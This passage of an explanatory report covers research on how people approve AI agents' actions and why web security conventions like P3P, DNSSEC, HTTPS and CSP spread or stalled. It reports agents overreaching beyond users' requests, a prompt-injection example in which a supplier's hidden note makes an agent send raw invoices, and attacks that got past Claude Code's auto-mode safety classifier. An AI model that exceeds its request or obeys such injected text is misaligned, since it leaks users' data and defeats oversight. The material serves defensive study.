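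Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habit, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the later group may have included more of them. Anthropic published the study to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful.

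Two smaller experiments found people more alert. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary short prompt, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

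The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of the gap, but a likely one is how often bad requests appeared. They were common in the two smaller experiments, while Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens of routine prompts, which is closer to real work.

Longer-term evidence also suggests that approval becomes habitual. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in early reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while they wrote less in their comments. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Both findings count against the explanation that the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues conclude that growing trust can't explain the whole change.

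Expertise and awareness do not solve the problem either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

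Many users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Of these, 105 involved user review, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Another 31 cases involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

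### Fewer prompts or better ones

If frequent prompts make approval a habit, agents could ask less often, and some do this by asking the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently think about plans, though they may be objecting to the programming approach and not to a danger. A user approving a plan also can't foresee a prompt injection. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the file it is about to send.

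Another way to cut prompts is to let users set rules in advance. Yan gave one group four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information) and asked them to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. This group got fewer prompts but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action individually. Most of the excessive actions that went ahead did so because someone pressed "approve". It isn't clear why people who had just set their own rules were more willing to approve them.

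Rules that users write during their work tend to be too broad. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which allows almost anything. Software could instead learn rules from a user's past decisions, but repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115.

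More informative prompts can also reduce approvals of unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions and found that people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the short prompt and 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action. The figure fell to 32.5% when people also saw the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. It was 24.2% when the prompt used the same facts to explain the combined effect of the steps, though that last improvement could be chance. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 with the fullest one, so someone who answered a hundred of the fullest prompts a day would spend almost an hour on them. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only for a few actions.

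Something then has to choose which actions need the user's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found that no commercial product yet adjusted its prompts to the risk of each action. Anthropic's auto mode, the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code since August, comes close to doing so. A classifier checks each action and allows those it judges safe. If it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to proceed or asks the user.

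Yan's experiment suggests that selecting which actions to show people isn't enough. In a third group, a model approved the routine actions and referred 10 of the 18 to the user, including all 7 excessive ones. People still approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than when they had to decide on everything. Auto mode differs because the classifier can refuse an action itself, but it also makes mistakes. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Even after Anthropic had strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves. Some technical limits need neither a prompt nor a classifier, because the agent can't reach the data.

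An employer can also decide for its staff. After the Docs worm, Google advised administrators to review outside applications' access to their organisations' accounts. Administrators can now choose which mode Claude Code starts in, turn auto mode off, and block specific actions even if an employee asks for them. They have more time and knowledge than an employee in the middle of a task, and they make each decision once for everyone, so habit matters less. But Ruth has no administrator for her own accounts. Administrator approval also does little against thefts like the one at Salesloft, because Drift was a legitimate product that hundreds of companies had good reason to connect.

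## Which web security conventions stalled, and why?

OAuth spread widely enough for the weaknesses of its consent screens to matter. Other conventions for protecting people on the web stalled even though standards bodies and large companies backed them. Engineers and economists have a fairly good theory of why, though two researchers who relied on it made a forecast that turned out to be too optimistic.

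### What makes a protocol spread

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, compared internet protocols that had spread with others that hadn't. They wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF. They would wait five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. At the start, it mattered most that a protocol met a real need, with benefits that outweighed its drawbacks, and that early adopters gained something before the rest of the internet joined. It also helped if the people who did the work were the ones who benefited. Good technical design made little difference at first, which fits the fact that few providers use GNAP, the cleaner alternative to OAuth.

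The same-origin policy met these conditions easily. Netscape wrote the code, and its own users were safer the next day, whatever other browsers did.

*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) added that the benefits have to exceed the costs for each organisation, not just in total. If the benefits come only after many others have switched, each organisation does best to wait. Competitors may also hold back for fear of losing customers to each other if the change breaks something. Somebody then has to get them to move together, as the non-profit Internet Society did in 2012 for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

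### A protection that nobody wants first

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this kind of waiting. In a simplified version, 1,000 online shops could each pay £300 a year for signatures that prove their sites are genuine. If browsers refused to open unsigned shops, each signed shop would save £1,000 a year in fraud. But browser makers won't do that until 600 shops have signatures, because otherwise their users would lose too many places to buy from.

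The first shop to sign pays £300 and gets nothing, and so does a shop that joins after 300 others. A shop comes out £700 ahead only if at least 599 others have already signed. If all 1,000 signed, they would together be £700,000 a year better off, but no shop has a reason to go first.

A subsidy of £250 per shop isn't enough, because the first shop to sign would still lose £50. A law that made 200 shops sign would cost them a total of £60,000 a year with no benefit, but if it covered 599 shops, the other 401 would sign voluntarily. Another remedy is to bundle signing with an unrelated saving. If that saving were £350 a year per shop, every shop would gain £50 from the first day.

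In Ozment and Schechter's model, each user's benefit from joining grows gradually with *x*, the share of users who have joined. The benefit is B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is each user's benefit once everyone has joined. If M is 5 and joining costs 3 in the same units, the benefit equals the cost at x = (e³ − 1)/(e⁵ − 1), or about 13%. Beyond that tipping point, people join without any pressure.

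Protocols that prove who sent something have a second drawback. Suppose Ruth gets an unsigned email that appears to come from her hotel. It may be a forgery, or the hotel may not have adopted signatures yet. Accepting unsigned email leaves her open to forgeries, but rejecting it cuts her off from everyone who hasn't joined. Suppose losing contact with all of them is a loss of 4, which shrinks in proportion as they join. Her total loss is then 3 + 4(1 − x), and the tipping point rises from 13% to about 62%.

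SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, avoided this problem. A company could switch its own staff and servers and get nearly the full benefit at once. Content Security Policy, a browser defence against injected scripts, also protects a site as soon as that site turns it on. HTTPS had a harder start. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but in 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, compared with 40 million .com names.

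In the model, people wait to see what others have done. Ozment and Schechter contrast it with an older model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which identical firms that know each other's interests always switch to a better standard. On that view, firms hold back because they are uncertain about each other, and a credible deadline might remove that uncertainty.

Four stalled conventions provide a test of these ideas. P3P was a format for privacy policies that browsers could read, and Do Not Track let users signal that they did not want sites to track them across the web. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the internet's address directory (DNS). User-Managed Access (UMA) extends OAuth so that people can share their data with each other.

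| Convention | Sponsor and date | Who bore the cost | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | W3C, 2002 | Websites | Their visitors |
| Do Not Track | Browser makers and the W3C, from 2011 | Advertisers and the sites that carry their ads | Visitors |
| DNSSEC | IETF, current version 2005 | Domain owners, the registries that run .com and similar endings, and internet providers | Users whose provider checks the signatures |
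| UMA | Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, 2015 | Online services | People who share data |

### Promises that nobody checked

Hardly anyone reads privacy policies or consent screens. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the policies of all the sites they visit, even reading each policy only once. Cranor led the W3C group that wrote the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) to let browsers read policies for their users.

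The W3C began work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997, when Congress and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing companies about online privacy. It first planned for browsers to negotiate with each site over the user's data, but dropped this because it was complicated, companies weren't interested, and it might not have helped users. In the final version, a site published its privacy policy as a structured file. It could also attach a summary, called a compact policy, to its cookies, made of short codes such as FIN for financial information.

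Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to adopt P3P. By default, Internet Explorer 6 rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or with one stating that the third party collected personal data without offering a choice. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2003 survey in which about 10% of 5,739 sites had adopted P3P.

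But Internet Explorer only checked a policy for combinations of codes on a list of bad ones, so a false policy could pass, and so could a made-up word. Amazon's compact policy was "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK". Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. With default settings, Internet Explorer let through the cookies of 98% of the sites with invalid policies. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy from a Microsoft support page and some blog posts, which recommended it as a way to stop the browser from blocking cookies.

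Some errors were innocent, such as swapped letters, and the sample wasn't random. But Leon and colleagues looked only for mistakes visible in the policy itself, so a false policy without such mistakes counted as correct.

The participants disagree about why P3P failed. Cranor blames a lack of incentives and enforcement. By 2002 the political pressure had eased, and most companies had lost interest. Regulators from several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding, but as of June 2012 Cranor knew of no public enforcement action. Praxagora's *Promises, Promises, Promises*, an essay written before the standard was finished, argued that companies backed P3P because they hoped to avoid enforcement.

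Facebook blamed P3P, saying the standard was out of date because most browsers didn't fully support it. Amazon said P3P's categories were too crude to describe what Amazon did. TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices, didn't check their P3P policies, and those policies had errors as often as other sites' did. TRUSTe's president blamed implementation difficulties and "disregard by consumers".

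In February 2012 Microsoft accused Google of exploiting a "nuance" in P3P to get around Internet Explorer's privacy settings, according to Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012). Google's head of communications, Whetstone, replied that no modern site could practically comply, according to *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*. She cited the 11,000 invalid policies as evidence that the system had stopped working. Leon and colleagues had used the same number to argue that regulators should act.

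Google was right that P3P was nearly dead by then, but this doesn't explain why. Cranor thinks an accurate compact policy would probably have led Internet Explorer to block Facebook's cookies, since Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking. Honest sites therefore did worse than dishonest ones. The claim that consumers didn't care is also doubtful. In an experiment Cranor describes, 89 people bought goods with their own credit cards through a search engine. When the results included privacy ratings, a significant number paid more to buy from sites with better policies. But they saw the ratings while choosing where to buy, and people rarely see a privacy policy at that point.

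A 2002 US law required federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies (World Privacy Forum, *Many Failures*), but it gave no one else a reason to do the same. The W3C closed its group for the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard for such policies, in 2006 because too few companies were taking part. The next version, *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), remained an unfinished note until the W3C formally retired it in 2018.

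Do Not Track was a browser setting that added one line, `DNT: 1`, to each request to tell the site and its advertisers that the user did not want to be tracked. Several browsers offered it, but few websites acted on it, so turning it on usually had no effect. The W3C spent years trying to agree on how sites should respond to the signal, and gave up in January 2019.

Cranor had expected the effort to fail without new laws. She said in MediaPost's *Professor* that the trouble with voluntary privacy standards is that "the industry considers them entirely optional". On her website, she predicted that any future privacy standard without enforcement would also fail.

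Advertisers attributed the failure of Do Not Track to Microsoft's 2012 announcement that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default, arguing that a default doesn't express a user's choice. The complaint was reasonable for that browser, but most sites also ignored the signal from browsers whose users had deliberately turned it on.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, supports Cranor's argument. It works almost the same way, but California law requires websites to treat it as an instruction not to sell or share the user's data. The state's attorney general began enforcing this requirement in 2022, and several other states have passed similar rules. But those rules applied to websites, and the most popular browsers were slow to offer the setting.

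P3P and Do Not Track had no tipping point. In the shop example, a shop benefits from signing once enough others have signed. But a site that stops tracking its visitors loses advertising income however many other sites have stopped, and it could gain by cheating even if every other site were honest. Wider adoption would therefore not have been enough without someone to check on sites and penalise those that cheated.

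### Protection that depends on other people

DNSSEC is much more like the example of the shops. When Ruth opens example.com, her computer asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the server's numerical address. An attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi can send back a false address. With DNSSEC, the root of the directory signs the key for .com, .com signs the key for example.com, and example.com signs its own records. A computer that starts with the root's key can check each signature in turn.

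This protects Ruth only if the owner of example.com signs its records and Ruth's resolver checks the signatures. A resolver is the server that looks up addresses for her, and her internet provider usually runs or chooses it.

Misell, Steurer and colleagues write in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* that DNSSEC is more than 30 years old. In 2006 the US government was paying for free software and preparing to require DNSSEC at some of its own agencies. Ozment and Schechter expected these measures, along with bundled extras, to bring in most of those who would benefit, though they didn't say how fast. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS that criminals could have used to send people to false sites. About two years later, Kaplan quoted the head of an industry coalition in *Trust net* as saying that adoption was gaining steam.

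By 2023, operators had signed 92% of top-level zones, such as .com, with DNSSEC, according to *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023), a post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific region's internet address registry. There are fewer than 1,500 of these zones, and ICANN, which manages the root, requires signing in its contracts for the newer ones. But owners had signed only 4.3% of the names under .com.

CircleID, a site for the domain-name industry, cites worldwide rates for 2025 of 36% for validation (checking signatures) and 7% for signing. The validation rate mostly reflects which resolver providers have chosen for their customers, while the signing rate reflects what domain owners have done. Whisper Security found signatures on 4.7% of 209 million domains with generic endings such as .com, and on 12.6% of the popular sites among them. Adoption is still rising. Verisign (2026), the company that runs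 .com, reported that the number of records linking a signed domain to the zone above it grew by 795,410 between October 2025 and February 2026.

DNSSEC protects a query only if the domain is signed and the signature is validated, so the share of queries protected is far lower than the share that meets either condition. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's large public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. Only 0.54% were validated end to end, partly because few of the devices and servers that send queries to Cloudflare ask for signatures.

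Validation also varies widely by country. APNIC (2025) gave rates of 95% for Iceland and 85% for New Zealand, but only 10% for Portugal and 9% for Romania, which it listed among the places where providers were turning validation off. Some providers don't see the case for it. If a site's owner makes a mistake with the signatures, customers of a provider that validates can't reach the site, and they may well blame the provider.

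Domain owners have a similar problem, since they have to manage cryptographic keys, can make their site unreachable through an error, and protect only visitors whose resolvers check the signatures. Registries also gained little. Ozment and Schechter cite a study in which full deployment multiplied a registry's bandwidth by two or three, and it reported "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries.

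Engineers who work on DNSSEC often blame its slow adoption on its complexity. In 2017, many of the companies that sold domain names with DNSSEC support failed to publish all the records it needs. Christof Fetzer and Trevor Jim suspected that VeriSign had a conflict of interest, because it ran .com and also sold HTTPS certificates, and DNSSEC could partly replace those certificates. Ozment and Schechter doubted this, since competition had already driven the price of a basic certificate down to about $20. VeriSign's reluctance can't explain much of the slow adoption, because VeriSign signed .com in 2011 and most owners of .com names still haven't signed theirs.

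Weak demand probably explains more of why DNSSEC stalled. Most websites now use HTTPS, so an attacker who sends Ruth to a false address usually can't present the right certificate, and her browser warns her. DNSSEC would add a second defence against an attack that HTTPS already mostly stops.

The extra features bundled with DNSSEC didn't help its adoption because domain owners could get them separately. Ozment and Schechter had hoped that SPF and DKIM, two methods for detecting forged email, would encourage domain owners to sign their DNS records, but noted that both are useful without DNSSEC. They also hoped for a signed DNS record telling browsers to insist on HTTPS for a site. Browser makers instead adopted a header that the site sends itself, which works without DNSSEC.

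If complexity is the main obstacle, automation should help. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) lists working systems at several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic. Most are in countries where signing and validation are already common, so it's hard to tell how much of that adoption the automation caused. The same systems can't yet run for .com, which has 159.4 million names, because ICANN would have to approve them and small differences between the national versions are delaying approval. Automation could still succeed where ordinary subsidies failed, because it removes nearly the entire cost of signing for domain owners. In the example of the shops, a subsidy worked only if it covered the entire cost.

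UMA came from a working group led by the Forrester analyst who had defended OAuth 2.0's flexibility in 2012. OAuth lets Ruth connect her own assistant to her calendar, and with UMA she could also let a colleague's software read it, even while she is offline. She sets her rules at one authorization server, which can control access to her data at several services. When the colleague's program requests access to the calendar, the calendar service gives the program a ticket that represents the request and sends it to the authorization server. That server checks the colleague's identity against Ruth's rules and, if they allow access, issues a token.

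Some login software supports UMA, including the open-source server Keycloak. UMA is mostly used inside organisations' own systems, so its use is hard to count, but no large consumer service has made it the usual way to share things.

Judging from the incentives, UMA probably stalled because the online service has to do the work and also give up control. A service like Google Docs already has a "share" button. Letting an outside server decide who may open its files would add new ways to fail without attracting many customers. Ruth would benefit most if several of her services joined, but she can't make them join. UMA has taken hold in the UK's pensions dashboards, a project to let people see all their pensions together, where the law requires pension schemes to connect.

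## Was it vendors, standards bodies or incidents that made conventions spread?

P3P, Do Not Track, DNSSEC and UMA all had a standards body or an industry group behind them, so a published text was evidently not enough to make a convention spread. Netscape built HTTPS in 1994 and the IETF published a description of it in 2000, yet in 2015 only 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used it. By about 2020 the share was 95–99%, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). People usually attribute such jumps to a frightening incident, a good standard, or pressure from vendors, meaning the companies that make browsers and run the largest online services.

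### How HTTPS became normal

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser. Sites such as Facebook encrypted the login page but then sent the cookie that identified the user without encryption. Firesheep collected these cookies from everyone on the same open Wi-Fi network and listed their owners by name. Clicking a name opened that person's account. Engineers had known about the weakness for years, but Firesheep made it easy to exploit. Facebook began offering HTTPS as a setting three months later.

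In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet traffic. Google made HTTPS compulsory for Gmail the following March. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, which calls such monitoring an attack that protocol designers should try to counter.

These events led some large sites with many logins to encrypt their traffic. But most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015, five years after Firesheep and two years after the disclosures, so the events can't have been enough to make encryption standard.

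Part of the trouble was that a site needed a certificate, which usually cost money and took work to install and renew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority backed by Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), opened to the public in December 2015. It issued certificates for free and had software do the work. A program on the site's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value. The program publishes the value at an agreed address on the site, where Let's Encrypt looks for it. If the value matches, Let's Encrypt takes this as evidence that the requester controls the site and issues a certificate valid for 90 days, which the program renews automatically.

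Late in 2016, Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* reported that more than half of Chrome's desktop page loads used HTTPS. Threatpost reported early the next year that Firefox had also reached half. Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* (2017) quotes a figure of 66% for Firefox at the end of 2017. On Android phones, Chrome's share rose from 42% to 64% in a year, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*.

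Browser makers meanwhile began to put public pressure on sites that hadn't switched. In January 2017 Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. Justia (2017) reported from Google's developer conference that, from that October, the label would also appear on any unencrypted page once the user typed something into a form, and on all unencrypted pages in Chrome's private browsing mode. In July 2018 Chrome extended it to every unencrypted page.

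It's hard to divide the credit. The warnings can't have caused the rise to 50% on their own, because Chrome passed that mark before it showed any, though Google had already announced them. Let's Encrypt had issued about 28 million certificates by the start of 2017 and 177 million by the end, but those totals include renewals, so the number of sites was much smaller. Page loads are also concentrated on big sites, which could easily afford a certificate, so Let's Encrypt's price can't have mattered much to them. Of the 100 most popular sites, 71 used HTTPS by default in 2017, up from 37 a year earlier. The price probably mattered a great deal to small sites. The HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), an annual survey of the web, found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of sites.

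Chrome could become stricter only after most sites had moved to HTTPS. In 2022 it offered a setting that warns users before they open a public site without HTTPS, and in October 2025 Google announced that this would become the default a year later, with Chrome 154. Thompson and colleagues say widespread adoption made the plan possible. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, partly because Chrome doesn't repeat warnings for sites the user visits regularly. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have produced far more warnings, and users would probably have learned to click through them, as they do with permission prompts. Browser makers in Ozment and Schechter's model wait for the same reason.

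The last few per cent of page loads seem to remain unencrypted mostly because companies haven't paid attention to them. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that many used HTTP only to redirect people to an HTTPS page. Switching wouldn't be especially hard for them, and Google expected them to do it before the deadline.

### Chrome changes the default for cookies

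The SameSite label on a cookie lets a site limit cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's cookies. The browser sends a cookie labeled "Lax" when a user follows a link to her bank, but not when another site's page submits a form to the bank or loads part of it in a frame. Chrome supported the label from 2016, but developers had to add it, and many had never heard of it.

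Google then reversed the default, so that Chrome would treat every cookie without a label as Lax. A site that needed the old behaviour, such as a payment service embedded in other sites' pages, had to label its cookie `SameSite=None; Secure` and use HTTPS.

Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, a log by the project that develops Chrome's code, shows that Google introduced the new rule cautiously. The rule reached half the users of test versions in October 2019 and a small group of ordinary users in the week of 17 February 2020. Google enlarged that group twice in March. On 3 April it withdrew the rule from the ordinary version of Chrome, but not from the test versions. Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) explains that Google wanted to avoid disrupting websites that the pandemic had made essential. The rollout began again on 14 July, and on 11 August Google raised its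 target to all users.

Google never published a count of the sites that broke, but its precautions indicate where it expected trouble. Some login systems send the user back from one site to another with a form submission, and the new rule would have withheld unlabelled cookies from it. Chrome therefore kept sending those cookies for two minutes after a site had set them. Chromium also told developers to test logins through another company, sites spread over several domains, and embedded content. Administrators of company computers could restore the old behaviour until at least July 2021.

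No single incident prompted the change. Security researchers had been describing this kind of forged request since the early 2000s, and the IETF had been working on a text about the label since 2016. The change came in 2020, when one company with most of the browser market stopped waiting for websites to act.

### Spectre and a project already under way

The same-origin policy is a check in the browser's code. For years, browsers ran pages from different sites in one operating-system process, so the pages' data sat in the same memory and only that check kept it separate.

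In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but they leave traces in its fast memory that a script can detect by timing how long certain data takes to read. A malicious page could therefore read another site's data from the memory they shared, even if the browser had no bugs.

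Google was already working on a remedy, Site Isolation, which gave every site its own process so that the operating system would keep the sites' memory apart. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) write in *Site Isolation* that they had designed it against attackers who exploit bugs in the browser, and that Spectre "raised its urgency". The work came to almost 450,000 lines of code. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, Google turned it on for all sites in Chrome 67 for desktop computers about half a year after the news of Spectre, too soon for all that code to have been written in response.

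Reis and colleagues compared large groups of Chrome users with and without Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018. At the median, the number of processes that display pages rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and total memory use rose from 610 to 685 megabytes. Across the range of users, memory use rose by 9% to 13%. The time until a page showed its first content rose by at most 2.25%. Going back to an earlier page slowed more, by 28% (from 177 to 227 milliseconds) for the faster loads. In a test that opened single pages in an otherwise empty browser, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory, but few people browse that way.

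The other defences had drawbacks too. Browser makers had made their clocks less precise and switched off a feature for sharing memory between parts of a program, which disrupted applications such as the design program AutoCAD. Changes to the way browsers run JavaScript slowed some work by up to 15%. With each site in its own process, Chrome could undo these measures.

Websites had to do almost nothing to support Site Isolation. Google received about 20 reports of bugs in its implementation, none serious enough to turn the feature off. Google avoided breaking websites by isolating each "site", such as `https://example.com`, rather than each origin, because pages still used Netscape's `document.domain` to change their origin in up to 13.4% of page loads. A student's page at `https://example.edu` and the grades system at `https://grades.example.edu` could therefore still share a process. No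 standards body needed to approve the change, since no website had to know about it. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports that Chrome on Android isolates only sites where users enter passwords.

### Content Security Policy, which nobody enforces

Content Security Policy (CSP) addresses cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script onto someone else's page, for example through a comment form. The site sends the browser a header listing the places its scripts may come from, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. Firefox had a first version in 2011, and the W3C has published several editions of the specification.

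Many sites turned on Content Security Policy (CSP), as the theory of adoption would suggest, because a site can use it to protect its own visitors without waiting for anyone else. But most of their policies gave no protection against cross-site scripting. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Spagnuolo and Janc, 2016) examined the policies of about 1.7 million hosts, using a search engine's records. It found that 94.68% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts were ineffective, and that 99.34% of the hosts with a policy got no benefit against cross-site scripting.

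Lists of trusted domains were a large part of the problem. Suppose a shop allows scripts from `prices.example`, whose JSONP replies begin with whatever function name the request contained. An attacker who can add a script tag to the shop's page requests data from `prices.example` and puts code in place of the function name. The browser runs that code because it comes from a domain on the list. Spagnuolo and Janc found unsafe services of some kind on 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often allowed.

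The other common fault is the keyword `unsafe-inline`. Most sites write some scripts directly into their pages, and the browser can't distinguish these from an attacker's scripts. A strict policy blocks both, so developers add the keyword, which lets both run. Spagnuolo and Janc recommended marking each of the site's own scripts with a random value that changes on every visit, so the attacker can't guess it.

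Ten years later, CSP is much more common but not much stronger. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a June 2026 survey by the company's founder, which found policies on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites (21%), compared with about 1,400 in 2016. Of these policies, 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline` and 24.7% used random values. The *Web Almanac* found CSP on 21.9% of pages, up from 18.5% a year earlier, and `unsafe-inline` in 92% of the policies that set rules for scripts. The `unsafe-inline` figures probably differ so much because Report URI counts all policies, and the most common uses of CSP don't involve scripts. Both figures overstate the weakness somewhat, because browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` if a policy also has random values. Report URI sells a service for improving these policies, but its figures on this point are less alarming than the *Almanac's*.

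Report URI found the same pattern elsewhere in the ten years of data. The number of sites using a header that reports network errors rose from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021, and 97% of those send their reports to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and had turned the feature on for its customers. In the *Almanac's* data, CSP is nearly universal on LiveJournal's blogs and on sites made with GoDaddy's website builder, though the site owners probably never chose it. A provider can't turn on a strict policy as easily, because it doesn't know which scripts each site needs.

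### Email providers refuse the old methods

Twitter took about nine months to end password access for other programs, while Microsoft took more than three years to do so for Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. The password method Microsoft was removing, basic authentication, didn't support a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Attackers favoured it for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. *Switch to Modern Authentication in Exchange Online* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites a Microsoft figure that over 99% of these attacks used old sign-in methods.

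Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would end Basic Authentication for Exchange Online, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Why Basic Authentication for Exchange Online is So Bad* (2020) gives 13 October 2020 as the intended date for several protocols. Microsoft postponed the date repeatedly, and finally planned to start switching customers off on 1 October 2022. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Permits 3-Month Reprieve Before Ending Basic Authentication for Exchange Online Users* (2022) reports that customers who asked could wait until January 2023. According to Petri, the change left out the protocol that office printers and scripts use to send mail. Microsoft's customers were organisations paying for their email, which is harder to interrupt than a hobbyist's Twitter script.

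Many customers were exposed even though they didn't use Basic authentication. Quest's *Turning things off is harder than it looks*, a talk about the project, describes how Microsoft had enabled it for every customer at sign-up, and how protecting those who didn't know it was on became a main aim. Turning it off for customers who didn't use it broke nothing, so Microsoft could do this without the arguments that delayed the rest of the project.

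The best figure for the effect comes from Microsoft, which reported in 2020, before the general shut-off, that organisations that had disabled the old methods had 67% fewer compromised accounts than others. These organisations were probably also more careful in other ways, so the shut-off itself may have achieved less.

Google and Yahoo later applied similar pressure to people who send email. By 2015 the IETF had published SPF, DKIM and a third method, DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell receiving services what to do with mail that fails the checks. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced that anyone sending large amounts of mail to Gmail would have to authenticate it from February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the threshold at 5,000 messages a day and states that Gmail would permanently reject some non-compliant mail from November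 2025.

Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, from a company that sells email authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. It also cites Google's figures that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in the year. An earlier, milder Gmail rule had already cut them by 75%. These figures measure compliance, not fraud, because spammers can authenticate mail from domains they own.

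Many domain owners also did only the minimum. Google's rule accepted a DMARC record in which the owner asks receivers to take no action, and Report URI found that 51.4% of the sites with a record had never adopted a stricter policy.

### The cases side by side

| Convention | First deployment | Written standard | Enforcement | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Navigator 2.0, 1996 | IETF, 2011 | From the start | Expected attacks, then real holes in 1996 | Netscape, then other browser makers |
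| OAuth 1.0 | Small websites, 2007 | Community text, 2007; IETF, 2010 | August 2010 | Password sharing | Twitter |
| OAuth 2.0 | Facebook, 2010 | IETF, 2012 | Varied by provider | Developers' dislike of signatures | Facebook, Google and other providers |
| HTTPS | Netscape, 1994 | IETF, 2000 | Warnings from 2017 | Firesheep, the 2013 disclosures, free certificates | Browser makers |
| SameSite by default | Chrome label, 2016 | IETF draft, 2016 | 2020 | No single incident | Google |
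| Site Isolation | Chrome, 2018 | None | 2018 | Spectre | Google |
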